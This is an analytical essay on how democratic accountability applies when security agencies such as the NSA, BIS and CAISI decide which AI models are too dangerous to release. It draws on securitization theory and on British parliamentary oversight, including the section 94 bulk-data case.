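# Democratic accountability when security agencies govern AI risk

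## What changes when AI risk becomes the business of security agencies?

Governments have begun to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) systems are too dangerous to release, and who may use them. In the United States, and to a lesser degree in Britain, much of that work now falls to intelligence agencies, civilian testing bodies with a security mission, or officials who hold national security powers. Democratic accountability depends on whether legislatures, courts and citizens can see these decisions, question them and get them changed.

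Two American measures, less than two years apart, show how far the answers can differ. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a rule requiring companies to report on their largest AI projects. The Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal, published the text, including the threshold. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations (single arithmetic steps, a rough gauge of a model's scale) would have to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. BIS named the statute it relied on, explained over several columns why the government wanted the information, and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the threshold. Anyone could object until 11 October, and BIS specifically asked for views on the threshold.

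The other measure is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under it, officials devise a classified test of how useful AI models are for hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order is public, but the threshold is secret, and no agency published a draft of it for comment. Officials also had to design a framework for companies that volunteer their models for review. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they finished it by the August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

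BIS based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a national security statute. It had already gathered similar information from AI companies through a compulsory survey in January 2024, and it promised to keep their answers confidential. The proposal therefore doesn't fit very well into a contrast between civilians and spies. The open procedure also didn't produce a lasting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as unfinished that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump rescinded the order behind it in January 2025. So the openness came from the procedure BIS chose, and the bureau could have chosen a much less public one under the same statute.

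### Three kinds of shift

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security instead of ordinary politics. It can happen through a public declaration that a threat justifies extraordinary measures, or through the everyday work of officials who test, screen and set thresholds. In AI policy it has taken three institutional forms, which differ in who decides and whether the decisions are binding.

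Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision on covered frontier models lies with the director of the NSA rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, collects signals intelligence and works on cybersecurity. Formally, that decision does not require a company to do anything. The order disclaims any licence or permit requirement, and developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A commentary at the legal forum Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have gone further, since the order invokes no statute that would support a compulsory scheme.

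Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a company that declines the programme still cannot refuse the designation. Breaking Defense quoted his post in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

**A civilian body takes on a security mission.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).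 The federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). Most of the record on the centre's work dates from its time as CAISI.

CAISI has no binding powers. Its page on the NIST website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The centre is also small. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* put its staff at between 20 and 30 full-time employees. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives.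 UK AISI is part of the British science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The government set it up without any power to compel developers.

A civilian body with a security mission can still be open to the public. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI model gives a person attempting some task. Some secrecy is also ordinary in this work. The centre and the company Scale AI withheld the 600 questions in a chemistry test they developed together so that models could not learn them in advance, but Scale publicly described the test's purpose and the overall scores of about 30 models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

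But days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed, according to Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. CAISI may not have stopped entirely, because its page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the June order. Still, ABC News reported that by August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

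**A civilian agency uses national security powers.** BIS, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and is not an intelligence service. But it can bind companies by requiring a licence before an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on covered frontier models, the department applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the NSA-centred framework voluntary in name only.

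This interpretation comes from a think tank hostile to the administration, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. A company that has seen one office take a rival's product off the market has good reason to agree to another office's nonbinding request. Assessing each agency's binding powers separately will therefore understate the pressure on developers.

### What accountability means

People use "accountability" for almost any quality of good government, which makes it hard to say whether a particular secret threshold lacks it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrower meaning. The paper is about the European Union, but its definition applies elsewhere too. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court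 or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The scholars Bovens was reading disagreed about the last element, the possibility of consequences, and some thought explanation and debate were enough. He kept it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be informal. An ombudsman often can't punish anyone but still gets people redress, and a minister can suffer a good deal just from having to answer in front of cameras.

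Under this definition, transparency is a precondition of accountability but does not guarantee it. An agency could post every test score on its website and remain unaccountable if nobody were entitled to demand an explanation of the scores. The converse matters more for security agencies. A closed hearing can satisfy every element of the definition while the public learns nothing, provided the committee has the clearance to ask hard questions and the power to cut a budget. Anyone who describes an agency as accountable therefore needs to say to whom. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and warns that they need different information and judge by different standards.

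He also describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that no forum can tell who should answer for it. The June order handles this better than its critics might expect, because one named official makes the determination even though several departments build the test. Responsibility is less clear at CAISI. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If a test report goes unpublished under that arrangement, it is unclear whether Congress should summon the Commerce Secretary or the president's advisers, who are usually harder to summon.

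Deliberation is the consultation and argument that come before a decision, when outsiders can still shape it. Bovens classes these as forms of participation rather than accountability, since they involve no judgement on anyone's conduct and no consequences. The later *An Interactionist View of Accountability* agrees that accountability basically comes after the fact. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who expect tough questioning will often adjust their plans in advance.

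For AI, it matters a good deal whether oversight comes before a decision or only after it. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026), export controls kept Anthropic's models offline for nineteen days. Few courts or committees finish a review that quickly. A forum that starts work after such a decision can assign blame and perhaps prevent the next one, but customers will already have lost access. Failing to restrict a dangerous model is harder to correct, because a developer that has published it for download cannot recall the copies.

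### Five tests for a decision

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship. To judge a single decision, whether a rule, a letter or a secret designation, it helps to turn the elements of that definition into questions whose answers can be found. Four of the five tests below come from accountability. The test about prior objection comes from deliberation, and is included because judgement after the fact often comes too late.

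1. **On what legal authority did the officials decide?** A forum needs a standard to judge by, and a statute supplies the clearest one. The answer may itself be in dispute: an essay published by the Harvard Law Review treats the export regulations as a strained fit for AI models.
2. **Did they publish their reasons?** This is the duty to explain and justify, owed to the public as well as to a specialist forum.
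3. **Could outsiders object beforehand?** An objection counts only if it reaches the officials while they can still change their minds.
4. **Can someone independent see the evidence?** Without it, a forum can question the agency's account but has no means of checking it.
5. **Can the decision be reversed?** A court might annul it, a minister might overrule it, or a legislature might change the law.

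The last test covers only reversal, such as a court quashing a designation. What Bovens means by consequences is broader and includes penalties for officials, such as a director losing a job. Either can happen without the other, but for a developer or a hospital that depends on a model, reversal is usually the consequence that matters.

None of this requires an agency to publish its secrets. Hickok strongly criticizes the June order but grants that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. De Mooy points to a compromise that export officials have used for decades. They published the threshold, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods classified. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from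 a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and often on politics.

A decision can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a parliament has passed a law that lets the national cyber agency bar hospitals from using any AI model able to write working malware. The agency tests a popular model and bars it overnight. The ban passes on authority because the agency's notice cites the section of the law, so anyone can check it. It fails on reasons because the only one given is that the model fell short of security requirements, which gives a hospital nothing specific to contest. It also fails on prior objection, since neither the hospitals nor the developer had any warning. It passes on evidence and reversal because a judge with a security clearance may read the test results and quash the ban.

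Suppose instead that the agency publishes ten pages of reasons and takes comments for a month, but no court can hear a challenge and nobody outside the agency sees the tests. This agency would be more open than the first but less accountable, because no forum could check what it said or do anything about it unless parliament changed the law.

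## Why do scholars say that routine security work avoids democratic debate?

The five tests help only if somebody notices that officials have made a decision. Since the early 2000s, scholars in critical security studies, a branch of international relations that examines how issues come to count as security issues, have argued that outsiders often don't notice. They were arguing against an older theory, in which security politics is public and conspicuous.

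### The declared emergency

The older theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers whose best-known work is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998). They asked how people come to treat something as a threat, whereas strategic studies had mostly taken threats, usually military ones, as given. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but held that survival could be at stake in any of five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

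In their account, securitization begins when a speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something threatens the existence of a state or a community. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that the normal rules would have prevented. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compared the declaration to making a bet or naming a ship, which people do by saying the words. Philosophers of language call this a speech act. A minister who calls migration a security problem describes it, accurately or not, and also claims a special right for the state to deal with it by whatever means are necessary.

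Wæver was wary of such claims. He doubted, for instance, that environmental problems would always benefit from the security label, because the label brings to mind an enemy and a defence and gives the state a leading role.

Still, opponents can challenge a declaration. It has a date and a speaker, who is asking listeners to agree to something. They can deny that the threat exists, or accept the threat and reject the remedy. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, describes Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win over the public but got Parliament's agreement. Opponents of the war lost, but they knew what the question was and could look up how each member had voted.

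This safeguard is limited, because a declaration gives the public an opportunity to object but doesn't guarantee that the objection will matter. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is, by definition, a security problem when elites declare it to be one, which leaves the audience with very little to do. In the 1998 book, the audience can refuse the claim, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that the criteria for acceptance are vague. The claim only has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and nobody has settled how to measure resonance.

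### Security as office work

Other scholars thought the Copenhagen School focused on the wrong things. McDonald (2008), in *Securitisation and the Construction of Security*, criticized it for concentrating on dominant speakers and the moment when they intervene. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) agreed that threats are socially constructed, but thought the school focused too much on leaders, speeches and exceptions.

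Didier Bigo is the central figure in the alternative to the Copenhagen model. According to Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, Bigo holds that security need not involve survival or urgency and consists largely of everyday decisions by officials such as police officers, border guards and intelligence staff. These professionals manage the public's unease, and sometimes encourage it because it confirms their role as protectors. Bourbeau calls this view the logic of routine, and the Copenhagen model, with its public declaration, the logic of exception.

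Bigo borrowed from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea of a "field", a social space whose members compete for position but share interests and ways of gathering knowledge. In Bigo's account, security professionals have connected migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking in a single "security continuum". The connections may be real, but once the same offices handle all four issues with the same tools, other ways of understanding migration, such as seeing it as a result of global inequality, get less attention. The professionals owe much of their authority to the belief that they know better than outsiders what is at stake, and the academics and technical experts among them add scientific legitimacy. The point about experts applies fairly well to AI testing, where government evaluators and company researchers sometimes write the tests together, as CAISI and Scale AI did for chemistry.

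In *The Policy Tools of Securitization*, Thierry Balzacq (2008) studied information exchange, the European Union's main instrument against terrorism, and argued that securitization can occur without the assent of any identifiable audience. An official can connect two databases, for example, without giving a speech or asking anyone to accept that a threat exists. Such connections brought more people into security work and led some of them to see themselves as security professionals. Balzacq concluded that European counter-terrorism had, among other things, taken issues out of politics.

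Jef Huysmans has gone furthest in asking what this means for democracy. Huysmans (2011), in *What's in an act?*, argues that "little security nothings", practices and devices that seem too banal to debate, have largely displaced politically prominent speech acts. He leaves open, as a question for research, what a political act against security would look like if security no longer takes the form of a recognizable act. Huysmans (2014), in *Security Unbound*, is mainly about surveillance and the management of everyday risks, which spread without anyone declaring a national security crisis. openDemocracy's *Open University lecture* (2014), an announcement of a talk he was to give that May, describes traditional democratic institutions as having severely limited power over such diffuse practices.

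Huysmans thinks people still object to routine security work. In *Democratic curiosity in times of surveillance* (2016), he looks for the "uncoordinated disputes" that arise over things most people consider trivial. A developer who argues with a government tester about whether a model solved a task is having such a dispute. The argument may change the test result, but voters are unlikely to hear about it.

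The two camps disagree more about how securitization happens than about whether it can harm democracy. Wæver himself led a project on security and the public sphere from 2004 to 2009. The project page at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare*, describes a "security state" whose channels of power and information bypass the public sphere.

### The argument in steps

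None of these authors sets out the claim as a chain of premises. Combined, and applied to risky technology, their work suggests one like this:

1. Security agencies make much of their policy through many small technical decisions, such as what to test, how to test it and which score is too high.
2. Officials present each decision as a technical matter, and announce none of them as a political choice.
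3. Specialists take these decisions, and their authority rests on knowledge that outsiders lack.
4. Parliaments and the public mostly react to choices that somebody has announced as political, and rarely contest the rest.
5. Taken together, the small decisions settle a political question, such as how much risk people must bear or who may use a technology.

**Conclusion:** a country can acquire a policy on a political question that nobody voted on and few people had a chance to oppose.

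Officials will probably dispute the last premise, since they tend to regard a threshold as a measurement. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) answer this well in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* by citing Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the field of nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no greater than the routine risks of living, about 100 deaths a year per million people. An engineer can estimate whether a power station meets that figure, but whether 100 deaths is acceptable is a question of values. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with the estimate.

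Khlaaf and Myers West claim that American institutions set limits on acceptable risk through broad democratic deliberation during the Cold War, while AI companies and safety organizations now set them alone. This may somewhat overstate how democratic the process was in the nuclear age, since their example of a limit came from an engineer. They also blame technologists in industry more than security agencies. But their distinction between estimating a risk and accepting it applies no matter who sets the limit.

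The fourth premise, that parliaments and the public rarely contest unannounced decisions, needs the most evidence because the theory doesn't explain why a legislator couldn't ask about a threshold. The political scientist Andrew Neal has used the record of parliaments to challenge this premise.

### A threshold moves

An example shows how small decisions can add up. Suppose a security agency tests large AI models for hacking ability before release. The test has 100 tasks, each worth one point, and any model that scores 80 or more must wait 30 days for a review. The agency tests 40 models. One scores 93, three score in the 80s, five in the 70s, nine in the 60s and 22 below 60, so four models face review.

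In spring, after a run of ransomware attacks, a technical committee lowers the threshold to 70. In summer the testers observe that real attackers don't give up after one failure, so they allow a model ten attempts at each task instead of one. Suppose this adds exactly ten points to every score below 90. For the same 40 models, the results are:

| Stage | Threshold | Attempts per task | Models facing review |
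|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 80 | 1 | 4 |
| Spring | 70 | 1 | 9 |
| Summer | 70 | 10 | 18 |

The share of models under review has risen from 10% to 45%. Both changes had a sensible technical reason. The first added five models, and the second, made in summer, added nine more without changing the threshold. If most of those nine came from universities and small firms that can't cope with a month's delay, the testers have also favoured large companies, quite possibly without meaning to.

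If the committee had instead raised the threshold to 90 at the start, only one model would have faced review, and the public would have been exposed to more risk without hearing about it. The argument therefore matters as much to people who fear lax oversight as to those who fear too much of it.

But if the agency published an annual count of reviews, even a legislator who knew nothing about the test could ask why the number had more than quadrupled. The decisions in the example escape debate partly because they are technical and partly because the agency publishes no count, and the missing count is much easier to fix.

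### How well does the argument hold up?

Bourbeau objects that scholars of routine say little about how to tell a security practice from any other political practice. Food inspectors, drug regulators and the committees that write building codes also make many small technical decisions, and few voters could describe the resulting policy. If all of these decisions count as securitization, no evidence could count against the theory. Wæver had similarly objected to stretching "security" to cover every human need, which he thought would make the word meaningless.

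A narrower version of the argument has the advantage that it can be tested. It would count a routine as securitization only if a security agency runs it, or if officials rely on security powers or secrecy that an ordinary regulator lacks. It would then claim that such decisions get less debate than equally technical decisions elsewhere. If a civilian agency's pollution limits receive no more scrutiny than a spy agency's hacking threshold, the problem is how government handles technical decisions in general, and moving AI testing to a civilian department would not help much.

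Even a practice that looks exceptional may have an ordinary legal origin. Tugba Basaran, whose work Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss, found that governments often use quite banal laws to create places such as the waiting zones where airports hold migrants. Her finding supports Bigo's view that securitization doesn't need a dramatic declaration. But it complicates the claim that routine security work avoids democratic debate, because parliaments normally vote on ordinary statutes, even if few of the people voting think of them as decisions about security.

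The claim that routine securitization has no audience also looks too strong. Mark Salter, whose work the same review covers, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. The review also describes an "enabling audience", whose agreement allows officials to act. In American AI testing, that audience includes AI developers, because officials depend on them to volunteer their models.

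The complaint that routine security work has no audience may need rewording, because routine decisions do face people who can object, though these are mostly other officials and the companies under review. That might be worse for democracy than having no audience, since a large developer can bargain over a test in private and may favor a threshold that costs its smaller rivals more. Balzacq was more careful in 2008 than some summaries of his work, writing only that securitization can do without an *identifiable* audience.

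Bourbeau thinks scholars have wasted a lot of effort arguing over whether security follows a logic of exception or a logic of routine, because real cases contain both. Scholars who study only declarations miss the practices that sustain security policy from year to year, and those who study only routine can't explain why policy sometimes changes abruptly. His main evidence is France's detention of migrants.

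France was already detaining migrants when parliament recognized the practice in the Quilès law of July 1992. The country had about 80 detention centres in the early 1990s and could hold a person for up to 20 days. Meanwhile, ministers were making the kind of speech that the Copenhagen School describes. In November 1991 the interior minister, Philippe Marchand, called uncontrolled migration a threat to France's fundamental national interest. Charles Pasqua, who took over the ministry in 1993, warned repeatedly that French society might explode. But the number of people applying for asylum in France had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992.

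Detention continued to grow after the speeches softened. Bourbeau counts about 3,900 detainees in 1992, 5,000 in 1996 and more than 7,000 in 1998. By then, Lionel Jospin's Socialist government was talking about migration in fairly positive terms. When a freighter carrying 910 Kurdish migrants ran aground on the Riviera in February 2001, Jospin did not declare a threat to France, but within hours the authorities had turned a military base into a detention centre. Huysmans, in *The Politics of Insecurity*, similarly describes security policy as a gradual process shaped by earlier developments.

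The French case only partly supports the argument about routine. Parliament did vote on detention in 1992, and a 2003 amendment raised the limit to 32 days. But the first vote approved something officials were already doing, which is weaker control than deciding whether to start. Outside scrutiny also grew somewhat along with the practice. The Red Cross and other organizations gained partial access to the centres in 1995 and a little more in 1998. Bourbeau chose the case to illustrate how the two logics combine, so it can't show how often they do.

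For AI, his view is still more useful than either logic alone. Executive Order 14409 has elements of both, since a president signed it in public but left officials to set the threshold in secret. A legislature that debates only the order will miss the threshold, which determines which models the order covers.

### Studies of AI

Researchers have started to apply securitization theory to AI, but so far they have applied it more to government texts than to the work of government testers. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025 to find out why governments that use the same words, such as "safety" and "risk", regulate so differently.

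They built a network of terms for each jurisdiction, linking terms that appear within 15 words of each other. To remove accidental links, they scored each pair by comparing how often the two terms occur together with how often they would by chance. They then measured how many other terms each term connects to, and how strongly it connects to terms that are themselves well connected. They treated the first measure as a sign of what a government thinks it is governing, and the second as a sign of how it exercises power.

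In the European texts, "high risk" had the most connections, linking to about 37% of the other terms. The most influential terms were "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale, and "notified body", an organization that does these checks. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections, while the influential terms were areas of life such as education, employment and finance. "Safety" appeared close to "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the leading term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three use the same names but govern different things, with Europe governing a product that needs certifying, the United States a system to optimize, and China a part of the social order.

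The study has limits as evidence about routine security work. Its American texts include the 2023 executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, and they stop before the June 2026 order gave the NSA its role, so the emphasis on schools and jobs may already be out of date. Treating a well-connected word as a sign of administrative power is also a big assumption. And a study of published documents can't detect a classified threshold or a tester's decision to allow ten attempts instead of one. The European result is still useful because it indicates that routine alone doesn't prevent a parliament from debating a policy. Conformity assessment is very routine and technical, but it rests on product legislation that elected politicians debated and passed.

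### What the record should show

If the narrower version of the argument is right, four things should be visible in how governments handle AI risk.

1. Legislators will give far more attention to declared emergencies and new bills than to thresholds, test methods or decisions about single models. Regular parliamentary questions on such details, followed by changes, would count against the argument.
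2. Security agencies will publish fewer reasons and invite fewer comments than civilian agencies do for decisions of similar technical difficulty. If the two kinds of agency behave alike, security has little to do with the problem.
3. The affected companies will learn of decisions, and get a chance to influence them, before legislators and the public do. A company that hears of a restriction only when it takes effect would be a counterexample, and would suggest that officials can act without even a technocratic audience.
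4. Controls will outlast the declarations that introduced them. When officials do drop or loosen one, the pressure will have come from companies or from elsewhere in the executive, and seldom from a court or a legislature.

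## Does the record of parliaments support that argument?

Much of the best evidence comes from Neal's *Security as Politics* (2019), which follows British security politics from the early 1980s to the late 2010s. It draws on parliamentary debates and the work of select committees, the cross-party groups that examine each area of government. Neal also interviewed politicians, including three former cabinet ministers and a former member of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), the parliamentary body that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that critical scholars spent a decade discussing detention camps and other extreme practices while neglecting ordinary lawmaking, and that his own earlier book did the same.

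### Security moves into committee rooms

In the 1980s, the British Parliament fitted the critical scholars' description well. *To Speak Security or Not to Speak Security* (Neal, 2017) recounts that its rules barred members from asking questions about the security services. Until late in that decade, governments maintained the convention that the intelligence agencies did not officially exist. A 1989 act gave MI5, the domestic security service, a basis in statute, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) followed in 1994.

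The rules only partly explain members' silence, because many also chose to keep quiet. Some felt they lacked the expertise, and others thought national security too important for party politics. The former ISC member told Neal that the committee rarely split because "we all agree". Neal argues that this silence helped ministers and officials, since nobody disputed their authority to say what counted as a threat.

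Neal finds that this has changed. Committees have held inquiries into cybersecurity, border control, surveillance and the retention of communications data, as well as food and energy security. Members of Parliament (MPs) talk about security measurably more than in earlier decades, mostly without describing a threat to the nation's survival. Neal uses the term "arena migration" for an issue's move from one institution to another, here from a closed part of government into ordinary parliamentary work. Securitization theory does not allow for such a move, because it defines security as outside normal politics. Neal concludes that security has largely become normal politics, and that more security has meant more politics rather than less.

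*Book review* (Soares, 2021) summarizes Neal's two reasons: security policy now covers many more subjects, and MPs defer less to the government. They defer less in large part because many came to regret trusting Tony Blair's account of the intelligence on Iraq in 2003. When David Cameron's government asked the Commons to support military action in Syria in August 2013, some MPs rejected its assessment of chemical weapons use and demanded to see the raw intelligence. The government lost the vote, although Neal attributes the defeat partly to bad timing and planning.

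The growth in committee work clearly refutes the broad claim that parliaments leave security alone, but it is weaker evidence against the argument about routine. It measures activity, and some of it reflects wider use of the word "security". An inquiry into food security may involve no intelligence agency and no secrets. Neal also considers less flattering explanations, such as committees becoming more active on every subject or simply following the government's agenda. A count of inquiries also can't show how often MPs examined a technical decision, or whether officials changed anything afterwards. Mello and Peters (2018), in *Parliaments in Security Policy*, reviewed research on several countries and found that scholars still lacked a systematic understanding of how parliamentary involvement affects security policy.

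Neal also avoids saying whether the change is good. Sundaram (2021), in *Review*, admires the book but wishes Neal had taken a position, pointing out that professional politics in many countries is corrupt or violent. Moving security into a parliament improves accountability only if its members use their position to question the government, and they may instead compete to sound toughest.

Jef Huysmans, whose work on "little security nothings" is central to the argument about routine, studied the British parliamentary record with Alessandra Buonfino a decade before Neal's book. *Politics of Exception and Unease* (2008) examines when and how parliamentary debates after the attacks of 11 September 2001 connected counter-terrorism with immigration or asylum. Any politicians eager to present migration as a security threat had an obvious opportunity to do so in this period.

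Huysmans and Buonfino found that politicians were quite reluctant to make the connection, and especially to sustain it. They distinguish a "politics of exception", which resembles the Copenhagen School's declared emergency, from a "politics of unease", in which speakers treat migration as one of many insecurities for the state to manage. Both occurred in Parliament, and members contested them.

This is a problem for any theory that says routine security never reaches parliament, because politicians also used the less dramatic language there. But when a debate is about general unease, opponents have little to vote against. The study also covers what politicians said in public, so it could not include a programme that ministers had never mentioned.

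### Seventeen years of secret collection

Such a programme was running at the time. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, the law that privatized British Telecom, let ministers give secret directions to telecommunications companies. A minister had to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament unless he thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. Parliament had approved an exception that could keep it from learning how ministers used the power.

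They used it to collect communications data in bulk. Such data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The data went to MI5 and to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Collection began in March 1998, according to Privacy International, a campaign group that later sued over the practice. No minister told Parliament about it for more than 17 years.

Theresa May, then home secretary, disclosed the agencies' bulk collection of communications data under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 when she presented a draft surveillance bill to the Commons on 4 November 2015. The agencies published their rules for handling the data the same day, according to *Bulk Communications Data*, by the Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office (IOCCO), an independent inspector. On 7 July 2016 IOCCO published a review of section 94, which revealed for the first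 time how many directions, or orders to companies, existed. Statewatch's *Mass surveillance mandated in secret* (2016) reports 15 directions for bulk data and eight more for purposes such as supporting the emergency services. The review did not name the companies. It made nine recommendations, and IOCCO later reported that both agencies had cooperated fully.

Meanwhile, Parliament was debating the bill. After pressure from the Labour opposition, the government asked David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to review whether the agencies needed bulk powers. He reported in August 2016 that the powers had "a clear operational purpose", according to IOCCO's *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner*, but warned that changing technology would soon raise new questions about them. The bill became the Investigatory Powers Act in November. The Act replaced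 the vague power of 1984 with an explicit one and required a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, to approve each warrant for bulk data.

A few weeks earlier, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, had ruled on the old system. The case was *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), dated 17 October. The tribunal held that British law allowed ministers to order the companies to hand over the data, as New Law Journal's *Human rights* (2016) reports. But it also found that the system had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, until the government acknowledged the system in November 2015. The convention requires a state that intrudes on people's privacy to do so under rules they can find out about, and before then people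 could not find out about these rules.

Much of this case supports the scholars of routine. A decision affecting almost everyone who used a phone became routine office work, and voters went through three general elections between 2001 and 2010 without hearing of it. Even ministers lost some control. In a later judgment in the same case, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found in 2018 that successive foreign secretaries had unlawfully let GCHQ choose which data to demand from the companies.

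The practice had received almost no scrutiny while it was secret, but Neal's side can point to how much it received once it was public. Within about a year, an inspector counted the directions, an outside lawyer tested the case for them, a tribunal condemned the earlier secrecy, and Parliament wrote new rules. Parliament did not end bulk collection, though, and Privacy International still considered the new safeguards inadequate.

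It's harder to say who deserves credit for the disclosure. Privacy International credits its own lawsuit and complains that even the debates on the bill failed to bring out the facts. The dates only partly support its account. Since about 2006, the agencies had also been gathering bulk personal datasets, which are large files about people who are mostly of no interest to them. They acknowledged this in March 2015 in evidence to the ISC, and Privacy International brought its claim on 5 June, according to Stalla-Bourdillon (2016), in *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*. One programme was therefore disclosed through a parliamentary committee before the lawsuit began, though about nine years after the programme started.

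Before 2015, section 94 passed only the first of the five tests, legal authority, and only narrowly. Ministers gave the public no reasons and no chance to object, and independent oversight was too weak to satisfy the tribunal. Reversal was possible in theory because the tribunal already existed, but people who didn't know about a programme couldn't ask the tribunal to stop it.

### Too late, or too quick

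Section 94 suggests that what a parliament can do depends heavily on when it learns of a decision. Even after a disclosure, few members may be ready to use the information. Neal noted in 2017 that few MPs attended debates on ISC reports, and that most who spoke were current or former members of the committee. Their expertise had taken decades to build and had not spread much further. Defty (2020), in *Where is the Intelligence and Security Committee*, observed that the committee also depends on the government in practical ways, when a long delay in appointing its members held up inquiries.

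Declared emergencies pose a different problem, because Parliament learns of them at once but has hardly any time to think. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within days, MPs passed all stages of the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a single sitting. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian and unprecedented in peacetime, according to Global Campus of Human Rights. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the temporary act until permanent legislation took over in 2000.

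Before he wrote his book, Neal studied this pattern in *Normalization and Legislative Exceptionalism* (2012), which examines how Parliament makes counter-terrorism law in response to emergencies and how measures that begin as exceptions become a normal part of the law. This complicates his later conclusion, because security can become normal politics either when MPs learn to question it or when they get used to powers that once shocked them. *Emergency by Design*, a study of Britain and France, takes the more pessimistic view that ordinary law has absorbed emergency powers and made them permanent.

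MPs can also debate a threat without disagreeing much about its basic nature. *Legislating for Otherness* analysed what MPs said when the government asked them to ban terrorist groups, and found that their speeches repeatedly contrasted a liberal, responsible Britain with irrational and violent enemies. A critic could fairly say that such debates confirm the government's view of a threat more than they test it.

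Legislators do not always defer to the executive, however. *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Adrian Vermeule, 2008) disputes the common belief that frightened legislators give executives whatever they want. It examines three episodes, including Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of July 2005. In all three, executives met resistance from several parties and got far less than they had asked for. The Blair government wanted to hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge, but MPs allowed 28.

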